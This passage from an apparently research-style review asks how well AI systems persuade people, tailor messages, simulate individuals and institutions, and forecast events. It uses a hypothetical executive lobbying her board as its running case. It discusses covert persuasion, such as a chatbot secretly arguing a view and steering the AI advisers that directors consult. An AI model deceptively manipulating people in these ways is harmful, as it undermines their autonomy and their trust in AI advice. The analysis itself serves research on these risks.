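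Investigators can only rate operations they have caught, which creates a selection problem. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told CNA that some attempts may have gone unnoticed and that their targets have a reason to keep quiet. His caution applies even more to private persuasion, because a campaign aimed at millions of people leaves posts for analysts to collect, while successfully persuading a single official might leave no trace except a changed decision.

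### Eight weeks with a chatbot that hid its purpose

The most direct test of whether AI persuasion works outside surveys is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), which randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

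Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

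But the same experiment also produced a large effect in the condition where people did have that conversation, which supports Simon's view that the hard part is getting people to engage. The stealth chatbot's effect could have been small because the policy seldom came up, or because a chatbot that must hide its purpose cannot argue at length.

### Seven directors instead of millions of voters

In the earlier example, an executive expects her board to vote on removing her. Her seven directors already read her memos, attend her meetings and answer her calls, so the share of people reached in the calculation of average effect rises from 1.7% to nearly 100%. She doesn't need to buy advertising or get past a platform's identity checks, and reading what she sends is part of the directors' job. Most of Simon and Tadepalli's points about attention therefore give little reason to think a board is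 protected.

But several other obstacles are greater for an executive lobbying her board. The directors know the company well and can check a memo with lawyers, auditors and colleagues, and a false figure could make them trust her less at every later meeting. She can't gain credibility by posing as a trauma counsellor, as the Reddit accounts did, because the directors know who she is. Her rivals may have the same access to the board, and may be more willing to use it once they learn that she is lobbying.

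The directors also know that an executive fighting for her job is trying to persuade them, which may make her messages less effective. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a preregistered experiment with British participants, finds that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduces its effect. Labelling a message as AI-generated, by contrast, did not make it less persuasive in research that *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites.

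She also needs the directors to act, and the messages that change opinions may not be the ones that change behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by some of the same researchers as the contest with experts, conversations with AI led people to sign petitions and donate money. Information-dense conversations, which work best for changing opinions, were less effective at getting people to act.

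The executive's system can also learn little from a small audience. A campaign can try a hundred versions of a message on thousands of voters and keep the best. The executive can't do that with seven directors and one vote, and a director who notices a clumsy attempt at persuasion may warn the other six.

In a small group, the outcome depends heavily on how many members already support her. Suppose that three directors support her and four oppose her, so she needs one opponent to switch. Suppose also, for illustration, that a private AI system raises each opponent's chance of switching, p, from 5% to 10%. If the directors decide independently, the chance that at least one switches is 1 − (1 − p)⁴, which rises from about 19% to 34%. If she starts with only one supporter, she needs three of six opponents to switch, and the same improvement raises her chances from 0.2% to 1.6%. Real directors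 talk to one another, so one who switches might persuade others, or one determined opponent might keep the rest from switching.

The executive might instead try to influence the AI systems that the directors consult. Kalla's stealth chatbot is the closest test of this approach, and it had a tiny effect. But its users had no particular reason to bring up the economic policy, while a director preparing for a contested vote might ask an AI adviser about the vote every day.

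## Does AI persuade better when it knows the person it is addressing?

The executive facing a vote knows her seven directors, and a private AI system could keep a file on each of them. How much the file would help depends on what it contains. Demographic tailoring fits a message to facts such as a person's age, education or party. Personality tailoring fits it to traits such as openness to new experience, which software can estimate from what people write, read or "like" online. A dossier records one named person's past votes, the reasons she gave for them, and her earlier conversations. Much of the evidence is about demographic tailoring, but an insider is more likely to have a dossier.

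### Six facts about a debating opponent

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 900 people in the United States for ten-minute typed debates on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Some of the human and AI opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

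The five steps of the scale may not be equally far apart, so the researchers compared odds instead of averages. The odds are the probability that a final rating is above a given step, divided by the probability that it isn't. The table compares each kind of opponent with a human opponent who had no personal facts.

| Opponent | Change in the odds of agreeing more with the opponent | 95% interval |
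|---|---|---|
| Human with the six facts | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without the facts | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with the facts | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

An 81.2% increase in the odds is an odds ratio of 1.812. Leaving ties aside, GPT-4 with the facts was more persuasive than a human in 64.4% of comparisons (1.812 / 2.812). The same facts did not make humans detectably more persuasive, but the humans had only a few minutes to read them and work them into an argument.

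GPT-4 clearly beat people only when it had the facts, but this doesn't prove that the facts made the difference. Testing that requires comparing GPT-4 with the facts to GPT-4 without them. The researchers first reported a significant gap (p = 0.04, where p is the probability of a gap at least this large if the facts had no effect). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, traced that figure to a calculation error and replaced it with 0.07. The corrected estimate of the gain in odds is 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. By the same conversion, GPT-4 with the facts would beat GPT-4 without them about 60% of the time, but anything from 49% to 69% would fit the data.

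The change from 0.04 to 0.07 barely alters the strength of the evidence, and it doesn't affect the result against humans. The bigger problem is that each kind of opponent took part in only 150 debates, so the experiment could reliably detect only a large gain. Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, because only an overestimate is big enough to stand out from chance.

Debates are also an unusual setting for persuasion, because arguing for a side can harden a person's opinion. Participants tended to move away from their opponent's view in every condition except the one where GPT-4 had facts about them. GPT-4's instructions limited it to one or two sentences at each stage, so it couldn't win by quantity, as newer models did against expert debaters. Its style was much the same with and without the facts. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the facts changed which issues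 it raised, though they call this an open question.

### Larger experiments found little or no gain

Knowing personal facts about the reader did not make GPT-4 more persuasive when it wrote a single message instead of debating. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write 200-word messages on four issues. Participants outside the control group read a message tailored to as many as nine of their own attributes, one tailored to false attributes, or an untailored one. The table gives the effect of each kind of message relative to the control group, in percentage points.

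| Issue | Tailored to true attributes | Tailored to false attributes | Untailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

The untailored message was the most persuasive on average. Its lead over the accurately tailored message could be due to chance, but it was about twice as persuasive as the falsely tailored one, and chance is unlikely to explain that gap. Tailoring a message to a wrong profile can therefore be worse than not tailoring it. Each additional attribute used for tailoring added 0.13 points, which was indistinguishable from zero, and messages tailored to nine attributes had no detectable advantage over messages tailored to one.

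Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may misjudge what members of a group believe, or reduce them to a stereotype. Training on human ratings can push a model towards a group's most common opinion, so a message for Democrats may suit the average Democrat but put off many others. Demographic information may also be a poor basis for tailoring. It helps only if groups respond differently to the same argument, and several earlier studies they cite found that political messages persuade most groups by similar amounts.

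Argyle and colleagues' tailored messages didn't clearly beat a generic one, possibly because GPT-4 changed the presentation to suit the reader but kept the same argument. When they had a model summarise each message's main argument in one sentence, the summaries of tailored and generic messages overlapped heavily. If Salvi and colleagues are right that tailoring helps by choosing a different issue, this sort of tailoring should do little.

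The results conflict less than they seem to. Argyle and colleagues could detect only differences of about 2 points or more, so they could have missed the 0.4-point gain that Hackenburg and colleagues measured in their much larger *Science* experiments. Personal facts probably make AI slightly more persuasive on average. The debate experiment either overestimated the gain or took place under conditions in which it is larger.

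Message length might be one such condition. A chatbot that makes 25 claims in a conversation may include one that matters to the person without needing a profile, whereas GPT-4, limited to a few sentences, had room for only a few claims. However, a 200-word message also has limited room, and tailoring didn't help there. The topic may matter too. Research by Tappin and colleagues, cited by Hackenburg and Margetts, found that targeting by demographic and political attributes made messages more persuasive on some issues but not others. Advance information might also be redundant in a long conversation, because people reveal their objections as they type.

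None of this shows that personalisation by AI cannot work. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agree with their critics about this, since they had tested only one model and one way of instructing it. Reviews of older research can't settle the matter either, because only one of the studies that Hölbling and colleagues reviewed explicitly used personalisation.

### Messages matched to personality

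Studies of personality tailoring report gains more consistently. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues had ChatGPT write messages matched to people's psychological profiles in areas such as marketing and politics. Across four studies with 1,788 participants, the matched messages were significantly more influential than unmatched ones. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that the effect held even when people knew that AI had written the messages, and was stronger for some traits, such as openness, than for others.

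*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that political advertisements were slightly more persuasive when they matched readers' personalities. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that adding pop-up warnings to such advertisements didn't remove this advantage.

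The weakness of this evidence is that it often relies on how persuasive people think a message is, as in Simchon and colleagues' study of advertisements, rather than on how far it moves them. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, people who read an accurately tailored message were 4.3 points more likely to say that it would persuade someone somewhat like themselves, yet the tailored messages changed opinions no more than untailored ones did. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a similar gap in experiments on charitable giving, where changes to a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality altered people's trust and empathy but didn't consistently alter their donations. Matz and colleagues, though, also measured willingness to pay or donate, which is closer to a decision.

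### A person's own reasons and past conversations

Knowing what a person thinks ought to be more useful for persuading them than knowing which groups they belong to. In an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, GPT-4 argued with people about the particular conspiracy theory each of them believed. According to *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, this reduced their belief by about 21%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. But the figure doesn't separate the effect of addressing each person's own belief from the effect of presenting good evidence against it.

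The *Science* experiments come closer to separating them. In one version, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the chatbot each participant's initial rating and written explanation of it. In other versions, they combined these with nine demographic and political facts and used them to train either the chatbot or the model that picked its replies. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment. But a few sentences from a survey participant provide little information about that person, and someone who had hardly thought about the issue had little to reveal.

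Human persuaders didn't measurably benefit from drawing people out either. In 71% of the human conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied mainly on facts.

A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations accumulates information about the user. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received a summary of its earlier conversations with the person, which the researchers updated daily. Another group's chatbot received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the person's psychology, life events and habits. The control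 group's chatbot had no memory of previous days.

Repeated use did more than personalisation to change how competent and useful people found the chatbot and how close they felt to it. Personal information did affect how much participants disclosed and how receptive they were to advice, and the two methods of personalisation had different effects. In an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues, access to past chats made a chatbot seem more like a friend than a tool, but no more appealing.

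The chatbot in the Google DeepMind trial was not trying to change anyone's opinion, so the trial is better evidence of how a persuader might gain trust than of what it could do with that trust. If repeated contact matters more than personal data, an AI adviser that a director consults every day might win her trust without knowing anything about her beforehand. In a pilot, the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations, so the researchers instructed it not to, which reduced one possible source of influence. A company that wanted more influence over its users could omit that instruction.

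### AI-written letters to state legislators

Elected officials receive letters from strangers as part of their job, so researchers can test AI-written messages on them without a survey. In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner had students write left- and right-leaning letters about guns, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. They trained GPT-3, OpenAI's newest model at the time, to write similar ones. The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians* reports that they sent 32,000 emails, half written by students and half by GPT-3, to more than 7,000 state legislators.

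The study measured whether legislators replied. In their own account for Brookings, a Washington think tank, Kreps and Kriner report that reply rates for the AI letters and the students' letters differed by 2% overall, and not at all on three of the six issues. The offices apparently found the two about equally worthy of an answer. In The Hill's *Lawmakers struggle to recognize AI-generated emails, study finds*, Kreps says this matters because letters and emails influence which issues lawmakers take up.

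A reply doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Legislators answer people they disagree with, and an aide may have written the reply. The experiment also tested whether AI could pass for a constituent, not whether it helps to know a lot about the legislator. Current models write far better than GPT-3, but legislators' offices have had years to learn that constituent emails may be machine-written, so the result may not hold today. The result suggests that an insider might influence officials by imitating public demand, which depends more on sending many letters than on knowing much about each official.

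### How directors and officials differ from survey participants

None of these experiments recruited sitting company directors, and the one on legislators measured replies, not votes. The nearest evidence comes from differences among ordinary participants. In the contest with expert debaters, AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who already knew the issue well, but larger among people who started out less favourable to the proposal (8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement, against 3.7 points at the 75th). The second pattern may partly reflect that people who already agree have less room to move. A hostile director is both knowledgeable and initially opposed, so the first pattern suggests a smaller lead for AI and the second a larger one.

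Strong opinions might protect people from persuasion more than knowledge does, but the debate experiment's results are too imprecise to tell whether they made any difference. On the ten most divisive topics, GPT-4 with personal facts had no statistically significant lead over humans, but the estimated gain in odds was still 64.2%, with an interval from −14.7% to +216.1%.

Surveys don't reproduce the constraints that politicians and company directors work under. A participant can change her rating from 40 to 60 without explaining it to anyone, but a politician who changes sides must explain it to voters, donors and her party, and a director may have recorded her objections in the minutes. A dossier can identify these commitments but can't remove them. Officials also have staff, so a letter tailored to a senator's personality may first reach an aide with a different personality who has read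 a hundred similar letters that week.

Personal detail can also arouse suspicion. Even in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, where readers had little reason to be on guard, people were 3 points more likely to attribute a message to AI if it was tailored to them. The warnings that Carrella et al. tested did little to protect readers, but those readers had no colleagues to consult and nothing at stake.

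An executive who has worked with her directors for years already knows much of what a dossier on them would contain, so she gains only from what the AI adds. Akbulut and colleagues note that products such as Gemini and ChatGPT can already adapt their answers to personal details that users have supplied. If a director uses an AI company's own chatbot, an insider at that company might have an advantage that other executives lack, because the stored conversations could reveal far more about the director than the information used in these experiments. However, reading them would probably break privacy law and the company's own rules.

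Knowing the directors could also help the executive choose whom to approach, a benefit that experiments on message wording don't measure. Suppose she needs one of four opponents to switch and has time to work on only one. Three have a 2% chance of switching and the fourth has a 14% chance. If she picks at random, her chance of success is 5%, the average of the four. If she knows which director is most likely to switch, her chance is 14%, even if her arguments are no better. This advantage depends on predicting correctly how each director will react, which a private system might do by rehearsing the conversation with simulated versions of them.

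## Can a language model predict how a particular person or institution will react?

A simulated person is a language model prompted or trained to answer as a particular individual would. Many researchers call it a digital twin. The executive could try several arguments on a simulated director, then take the one that goes best to the real director. *Interpreting the Interpreter* (2025) proposes something similar for central banks, which can't test how markets will interpret a statement before releasing it. Its simulated traders read transcripts of European Central Bank press conferences and forecast interest rates.

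For rehearsal, the simulation has to predict how the director will vote and how her reaction would differ from one approach to another. It has to be right about her in particular, not just about people like her.

### How researchers build and score a simulated person

The simplest method is a demographic prompt, which lists a person's characteristics, such as age, education and politics, and tells the model to answer as that person. A richer prompt adds the person's survey answers or an interview transcript. For public figures, software can search their past speeches and writings for the passages most relevant to each question and add them to the prompt. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on data about people's answers or choices. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes one such model, Centaur, which learned from more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in psychology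 experiments.

To score a simulation, researchers hold back some of the person's real answers and compare them with the model's predictions. Accuracy measures how often or how closely the two match. People don't always give the same answer twice, so some researchers divide the model's accuracy by how consistently the person answers the same questions two weeks later. The result is called normalised accuracy, and 100% means the model predicts the person's answers as well as their own earlier answers do. Correlation measures whether the people who gave high answers are also the ones for whom the model predicted high answers.

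### What two hours of interviewing adds

The best-known simulations are in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also took the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family. The 2024 version of the study reported that the simulations had a normalised accuracy of 85% on this survey. A revised version, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, compares simulations based on different kinds of information about the person.

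| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Interview and survey answers, with a fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 95% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

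The first row shows that always picking the most popular answer, without knowing anything about the participant, already reaches 75%, so 85% is less impressive than it sounds. Demographic facts add almost nothing, but the interview adds about 10 percentage points of raw accuracy. Most of that gain remained when the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript (67.1%), so an insider might not need a large file on each director. The fine-tuned model's result is harder to reproduce, because the model learned from other participants' answers to the same questions it was predicting.

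The gains disappeared when participants made decisions with money at stake. In five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with another player, the simulation with the fullest information was off by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for the demographic prompt and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them under different incentives. A director's vote on whether to remove a chief executive is more like these games than like an attitude survey.

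### A larger test with weaker results

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited back people who had already answered more than 500 questions about themselves. These people and their simulated counterparts then answered the same questions in 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. The researchers compared their answers on 164 outcomes.

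Peng and colleagues calculated accuracy as 1 minus the average error divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model predicts 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Simulations based on a person's 500 answers averaged 0.748. Random answers scored 0.629, a model with no personal information scored 0.734, and a model with only demographic facts scored 0.746. The 500 answers improved accuracy by 0.002 over demographic facts alone, a difference that chance could explain.

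The correlation between real and simulated answers averaged 0.20, compared with 0.145 for the demographic prompt, so the extra information helped to tell people apart. Peng and colleagues explain how the correlation can rise without the predictions becoming more accurate. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate a feeling at 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic prompt predicts 3 for both, while the fuller file predicts 3 and 5. All four predictions are off by one point, but only the fuller file puts the two people in the right order.

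To decide which director to approach, the executive needs to know how the directors rank, and a correlation of 0.20 doesn't help her much. If answers follow a bell curve, the chance of ordering two people correctly is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation. At 0.20 this is 56%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The two projects disagree less than they appear to from their headline numbers. Park and colleagues predicted mostly stable attitudes from information about closely related attitudes, while Peng and colleagues asked about new situations. Park and colleagues' 2024 project also calculated its correlations across one person's answers to many questions, which is easier than telling people apart on a single question. Peng and colleagues had found that simulations resembled the underlying model's generic answers more than the real person's, but the revised version of Park and colleagues'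 work weakens that criticism. Its simulations built from both interviews and surveys matched the real person's answers 73% of the time and the generic answers 64% of the time.

Simulations can also exaggerate what is typical about a person. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) found that a few facts from the profile predicted the simulated answers in Toubia's data better than they predicted the real people's answers. A simulated director might then be more consistently cautious or loyal than the real one.

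Better models haven't yet made much difference. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Centaur and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the participants' data, and the highest correlation from any set-up was 0.23. If this pattern continues, an insider's advantage in predicting people would come more from private records about them than from a stronger private model.

### Why a group is easier to predict than a person

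Suppose people's reactions to a proposal average 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20. Someone who knows only that average can usually predict the average reaction of 1,000 randomly chosen people to within about 20/√1000, or 0.6 points, because individual differences mostly cancel out. But their prediction for any one person will typically be off by about 20 points. Adding a simulation whose answers correlate with real ones at 0.20 reduces that typical error only to 20 × √(1 − 0.20²), or 19.6 points.

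*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) shows how wide this difference can be by comparing real and simulated participants in 12 behavioural experiments from Toubia's data. One was a framing experiment, which tests whether describing the same choice differently changes people's answers. Changing the description shifted real participants' answers by 0.76 standard deviations and simulated participants' answers by 0.94, so the simulation predicted the group's reaction fairly well. But it barely predicted which people would answer higher than others given the same description, with a correlation of 0.003 between real and simulated answers. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028.

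Group predictions aren't perfect either. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the simulated average was typically 0.35 standard deviations from the real one, about the error researchers would get from asking eight to ten real people. Predicting which of two groups will agree more is easier. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that AI predictions got the direction right 84% of the time, compared with 77% for a simple statistical model using demographic facts. Predictions like these could help a company plan a public campaign, but they would be much less useful to an executive who needs one particular director's vote.

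### Central banks, parliaments and courts

Institutions might be easier to predict than survey participants, because their members leave long public records and must vote under fixed rules. *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) simulated the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Each simulated member had a biography, their own speeches and the economic data available at the time. The members discussed the economy, the simulated chair proposed a rate, and the committee voted. Over 218 meetings from 2000 to 2026, the simulation correctly predicted whether the committee would raise, cut or hold rates 91% of the time. Always predicting no change would have been right 66% of the time. The predicted rate was off by an average of 0.083 percentage points.

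The model could recite 97% of the real decisions from memory, so it might have been remembering instead of predicting. Kazinnik and Sinclair found a similar average error, 9.1 basis points, for the 22 meetings after the model's training data ended. This is reassuring, though the sample is small. Simulating the discussion did not improve the forecast, since mechanically combining the members' initial opinions gave an error of 7.5 basis points. We also can't learn much from the simulation about who would dissent, because the researchers set the threshold for dissent to match its historical frequency.

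*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports 93.75% accuracy in predicting the Federal Reserve committee's rate decisions in 2023 and 2024. The committee has eight scheduled meetings a year, so that is 15 correct out of 16, and one more mistake would have reduced the accuracy to 87.5%. *A Persona-based Rate Action Index* (Helm and Dassori, 2026) simulated 17 members using their speeches, testimony and meeting transcripts. Both the simulations and a simple average of each member's past statements recovered much of the members' reputed order, from those who favour higher rates to those who favour lower ones. For individual meetings from 2022 to 2025, the paper's method was right 69% of the time, compared with 47% for the baseline.

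A simulation of legislators is useful only if it predicts their votes better than the party line does. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) simulated 710 members in 47 votes. The best model scored 0.793 on weighted F1, compared with 0.666 for always predicting a vote in favour. Weighted F1 combines how many votes of each type a model finds with how often it is right when it predicts that type. The model identified the majority position of each political group 86% of the time, but it predicted too many votes in favour and almost no abstentions. A member's national party was the most useful fact for predicting their vote.

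*Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* (Helm, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated members of Congress that answered questions about a bill in the style of the real members' tweets. A classifier then predicted each member's vote from the votes of colleagues whose simulated answers were similar. Its median accuracy over 13 bills was 87%, but on some bills it did worse than assuming that everyone votes with their party. It also learned from other members' real votes on the same bill, which nobody has before the vote. The simulated answers therefore contain information about how members vote, but a lobbyist couldn't yet use this method to forecast a vote.

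Of these institutions, the US Supreme Court is the closest to a board, because it has nine members and a long written record. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (2016) used a statistical model, which predates modern language models, to correctly predict 70.2% of outcomes and 71.9% of individual votes over nearly two centuries. In *The Predictable Court* (2026), Stiglitz fine-tuned a model on fifteen years of court data, and it correctly predicted 82% of outcomes and 74% of votes in the term that began in October 2024. The best human players in an online prediction league have correctly predicted up to 85% of cases, according to *Justice Alito* (2026), a post by the league's founder on The Volokh Conspiracy.

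A model can also score well without understanding the person it is predicting. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested four leading models on every case argued in the following term and concluded that much of their accuracy about individual justices reflected the court's usual ideological divisions, not analysis of the case. An article in the National Law Review adds that the justices have a large public record of opinions, questions and votes, while lower-court judges often have a much smaller one. Company directors have an even smaller public record, although an insider may have years of their emails and board papers.

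War games are harder to score than any of these, because the crisis in the game usually doesn't happen. Researchers can compare simulated players with human experts who play the same scenario, but a close match would show only that the model plays like the experts, who may misjudge what a real government would do.

### Seven predicted votes

The executive needs the votes of four of her seven directors. Suppose her system predicts each director's vote correctly 80% of the time, a little better than Stiglitz's model did with justices. The chance that it gets all seven right is 0.8⁷, or 21%, so it will probably get at least one wrong.

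Say it predicts five votes for her and two against. Let A be the number of predicted supporters who really support her, and B the number of predicted opponents who do. She wins if A + B is at least 4. If the errors are independent, so that a mistake about one director makes a mistake about another no more likely, her chance of winning is:

P(A ≥ 4) + P(A = 3) × P(B ≥ 1) + P(A = 2) × P(B = 2) = 0.737 + 0.074 + 0.002 = 0.81

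Now suppose there is a one in four chance that an auditor has privately warned the board about her, and the system has no record of any warning. After a warning, a predicted supporter has a 50% chance of voting for her and a predicted opponent a 5% chance. Without one, the figures are 90% and 25%. The system is still right about each director 80% of the time overall (for a supporter, 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8), but its errors now tend to occur together.

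| Predicted vote | Chance she wins, independent errors | Chance she wins, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 3 | 63% | 65% |
| 5 to 2 | 81% | 77% |
| 6 to 1 | 92% | 83% |
| 7 to 0 | 97% | 87% |

Shared errors barely matter when the predicted vote is close, but they make an apparently safe vote much riskier. After a forecast of seven to nil, her chance of losing rises from about 3% with independent errors to 13% with shared ones. With shared errors, the variance of the number of votes she receives is np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ], where n is the number of directors, p is the chance that each supports her and ρ is the correlation between any two directors' votes. Here ρ is about 0.19, which raises the variance from 1.12 to 2.38. On a larger board, independent errors would increasingly cancel out, but shared errors would not.

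Real simulations make shared errors. The simulated members of the European Parliament leaned towards approval. The simulated interest-rate committee raised rates by half a point at meetings in 2022 when the real one raised them by three quarters of a point. Real votes also move together. The journalist Matthew Hutson described a 2011 project in which the votes of any eight Supreme Court justices predicted the ninth's with 83% accuracy. The executive might learn of the auditor's warning from one frank conversation with a friendly director, but a more detailed simulation of each director would still miss it.

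### Does rehearsing improve the real result?

An insider who rehearses wants to know what would happen if she tried something different, and simulations are particularly weak at predicting this. Park and colleagues' fullest simulations exaggerated the effects of five experiments by a median factor of 4.9, although they ranked the effects almost correctly. In four of Wang and colleagues' 12 experiments, the simulated effect went in the opposite direction from the real one. Trying many approaches makes this worse, because if the executive rehearses twenty arguments and picks the one with the best simulated response, she will tend to pick one that the simulation overrates.

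In Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulated committee, a president demanded an interest rate a full percentage point lower. When only the chair was under pressure, the other members outvoted him and the rate hardly changed. When all the members knew of a public campaign, the rate moved by about a tenth of the amount demanded. For a strategist, these results favor pressing the whole committee in public over capturing its chair in private, but they are hard to check. The historical test covered ordinary decisions, and the only well-documented case of a president directly pressing a chair is Richard Nixon's, before the 1972 election. The simulation's accuracy on 218 meetings is therefore weak evidence of how members would behave under such pressure.

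Lawyers already rehearse before human colleagues who play the judges. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) simulates the questions of individual Supreme Court justices, using 62 cases argued in 2024, by having a model predict what a given justice will say next. A good score would mean that the practice questions are realistic, but not necessarily that advocates who practise on them win more often. Testing that would require randomly giving the simulator to some advocates and comparing their results with those of the others. If ideology decides most votes, the effect on outcomes could be too small to detect in a few dozen cases.

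Practice might also help in ways that don't depend on accurate prediction, such as calming the executive or exposing a weak argument. In the closest measured test, though, the elite debaters hardly improved after practising against the AI that had beaten them, but they weren't rehearsing for a particular person. The accuracy studies support using a simulation to list objections that a director might raise, but they don't show that an argument that persuades the simulation will also persuade the director.

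## How accurate are AI forecasts?

An executive facing a vote also wants to predict events outside the boardroom, such as a regulator opening an inquiry or a rival making a takeover bid. Researchers can test forecasts of public events far more thoroughly than rehearsals with a simulated director, because they can check them against thousands of outcomes a year.

### How to score a probability

One outcome can't show whether a forecast of 80% was right, so researchers score many forecasts together. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Forecasts are written as numbers from 0 to 1, and an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

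Suppose three people forecast the same ten events, five of which happen.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Events that happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% for all ten | 5 of 10 | 0.25 |
| Skilled | 80% for five, 20% for the other five | 4 of the first five, 1 of the rest | 0.16 |
| Overconfident | 99% for the same five, 1% for the rest | 4 of the first five, 1 of the rest | 0.196 |

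A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as its forecasts imply. The cautious forecaster is perfectly calibrated but can't tell likely events from unlikely ones. The skilled forecaster is also perfectly calibrated and can tell them apart. The overconfident forecaster tells them apart as well as the skilled one does, but its forecasts are too extreme, which removes 40% of the improvement it would otherwise have over always saying 50%.

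*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) analyses AI forecasters with a standard formula that separates these effects. The Brier score equals uncertainty plus calibration error minus resolution, where resolution is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. For the overconfident forecaster, the score is 0.25 + 0.036 − 0.09 = 0.196. Calibration matters to anyone who acts on a forecast, since a plan that makes sense at 99% may be reckless at 80%.

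### ForecastBench and its adjusted index

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), describes its ForecastBench as the only benchmark that compares AI with them. Half of the 500 questions in each round are dataset questions, which a program writes from templates and public data. One might ask whether a share price will be higher on a certain date. The other half are market questions, which come from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people bet on or forecast events. The overall score averages the scores on the two halves.

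ForecastBench converts Brier scores into a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which a constant forecast of 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. It also adjusts for differences in difficulty, because the humans and the AI systems answered different questions. The 39 superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024. On market questions, the adjustment subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's.

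*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reproduces the calculation for the superforecasters. On the 57 of their market questions that had known outcomes, their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. ForecastBench adds this difference to the market's average error over all its questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026. The result is 0.0596, or an index of 75.6. The superforecasters' index had been 80.3 in April. It fell even though their forecasts hadn't changed, because the market did worse on the questions that resolved later, which raised its average error. Index scores from different dates are therefore not comparable.

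### The gap closed during 2026

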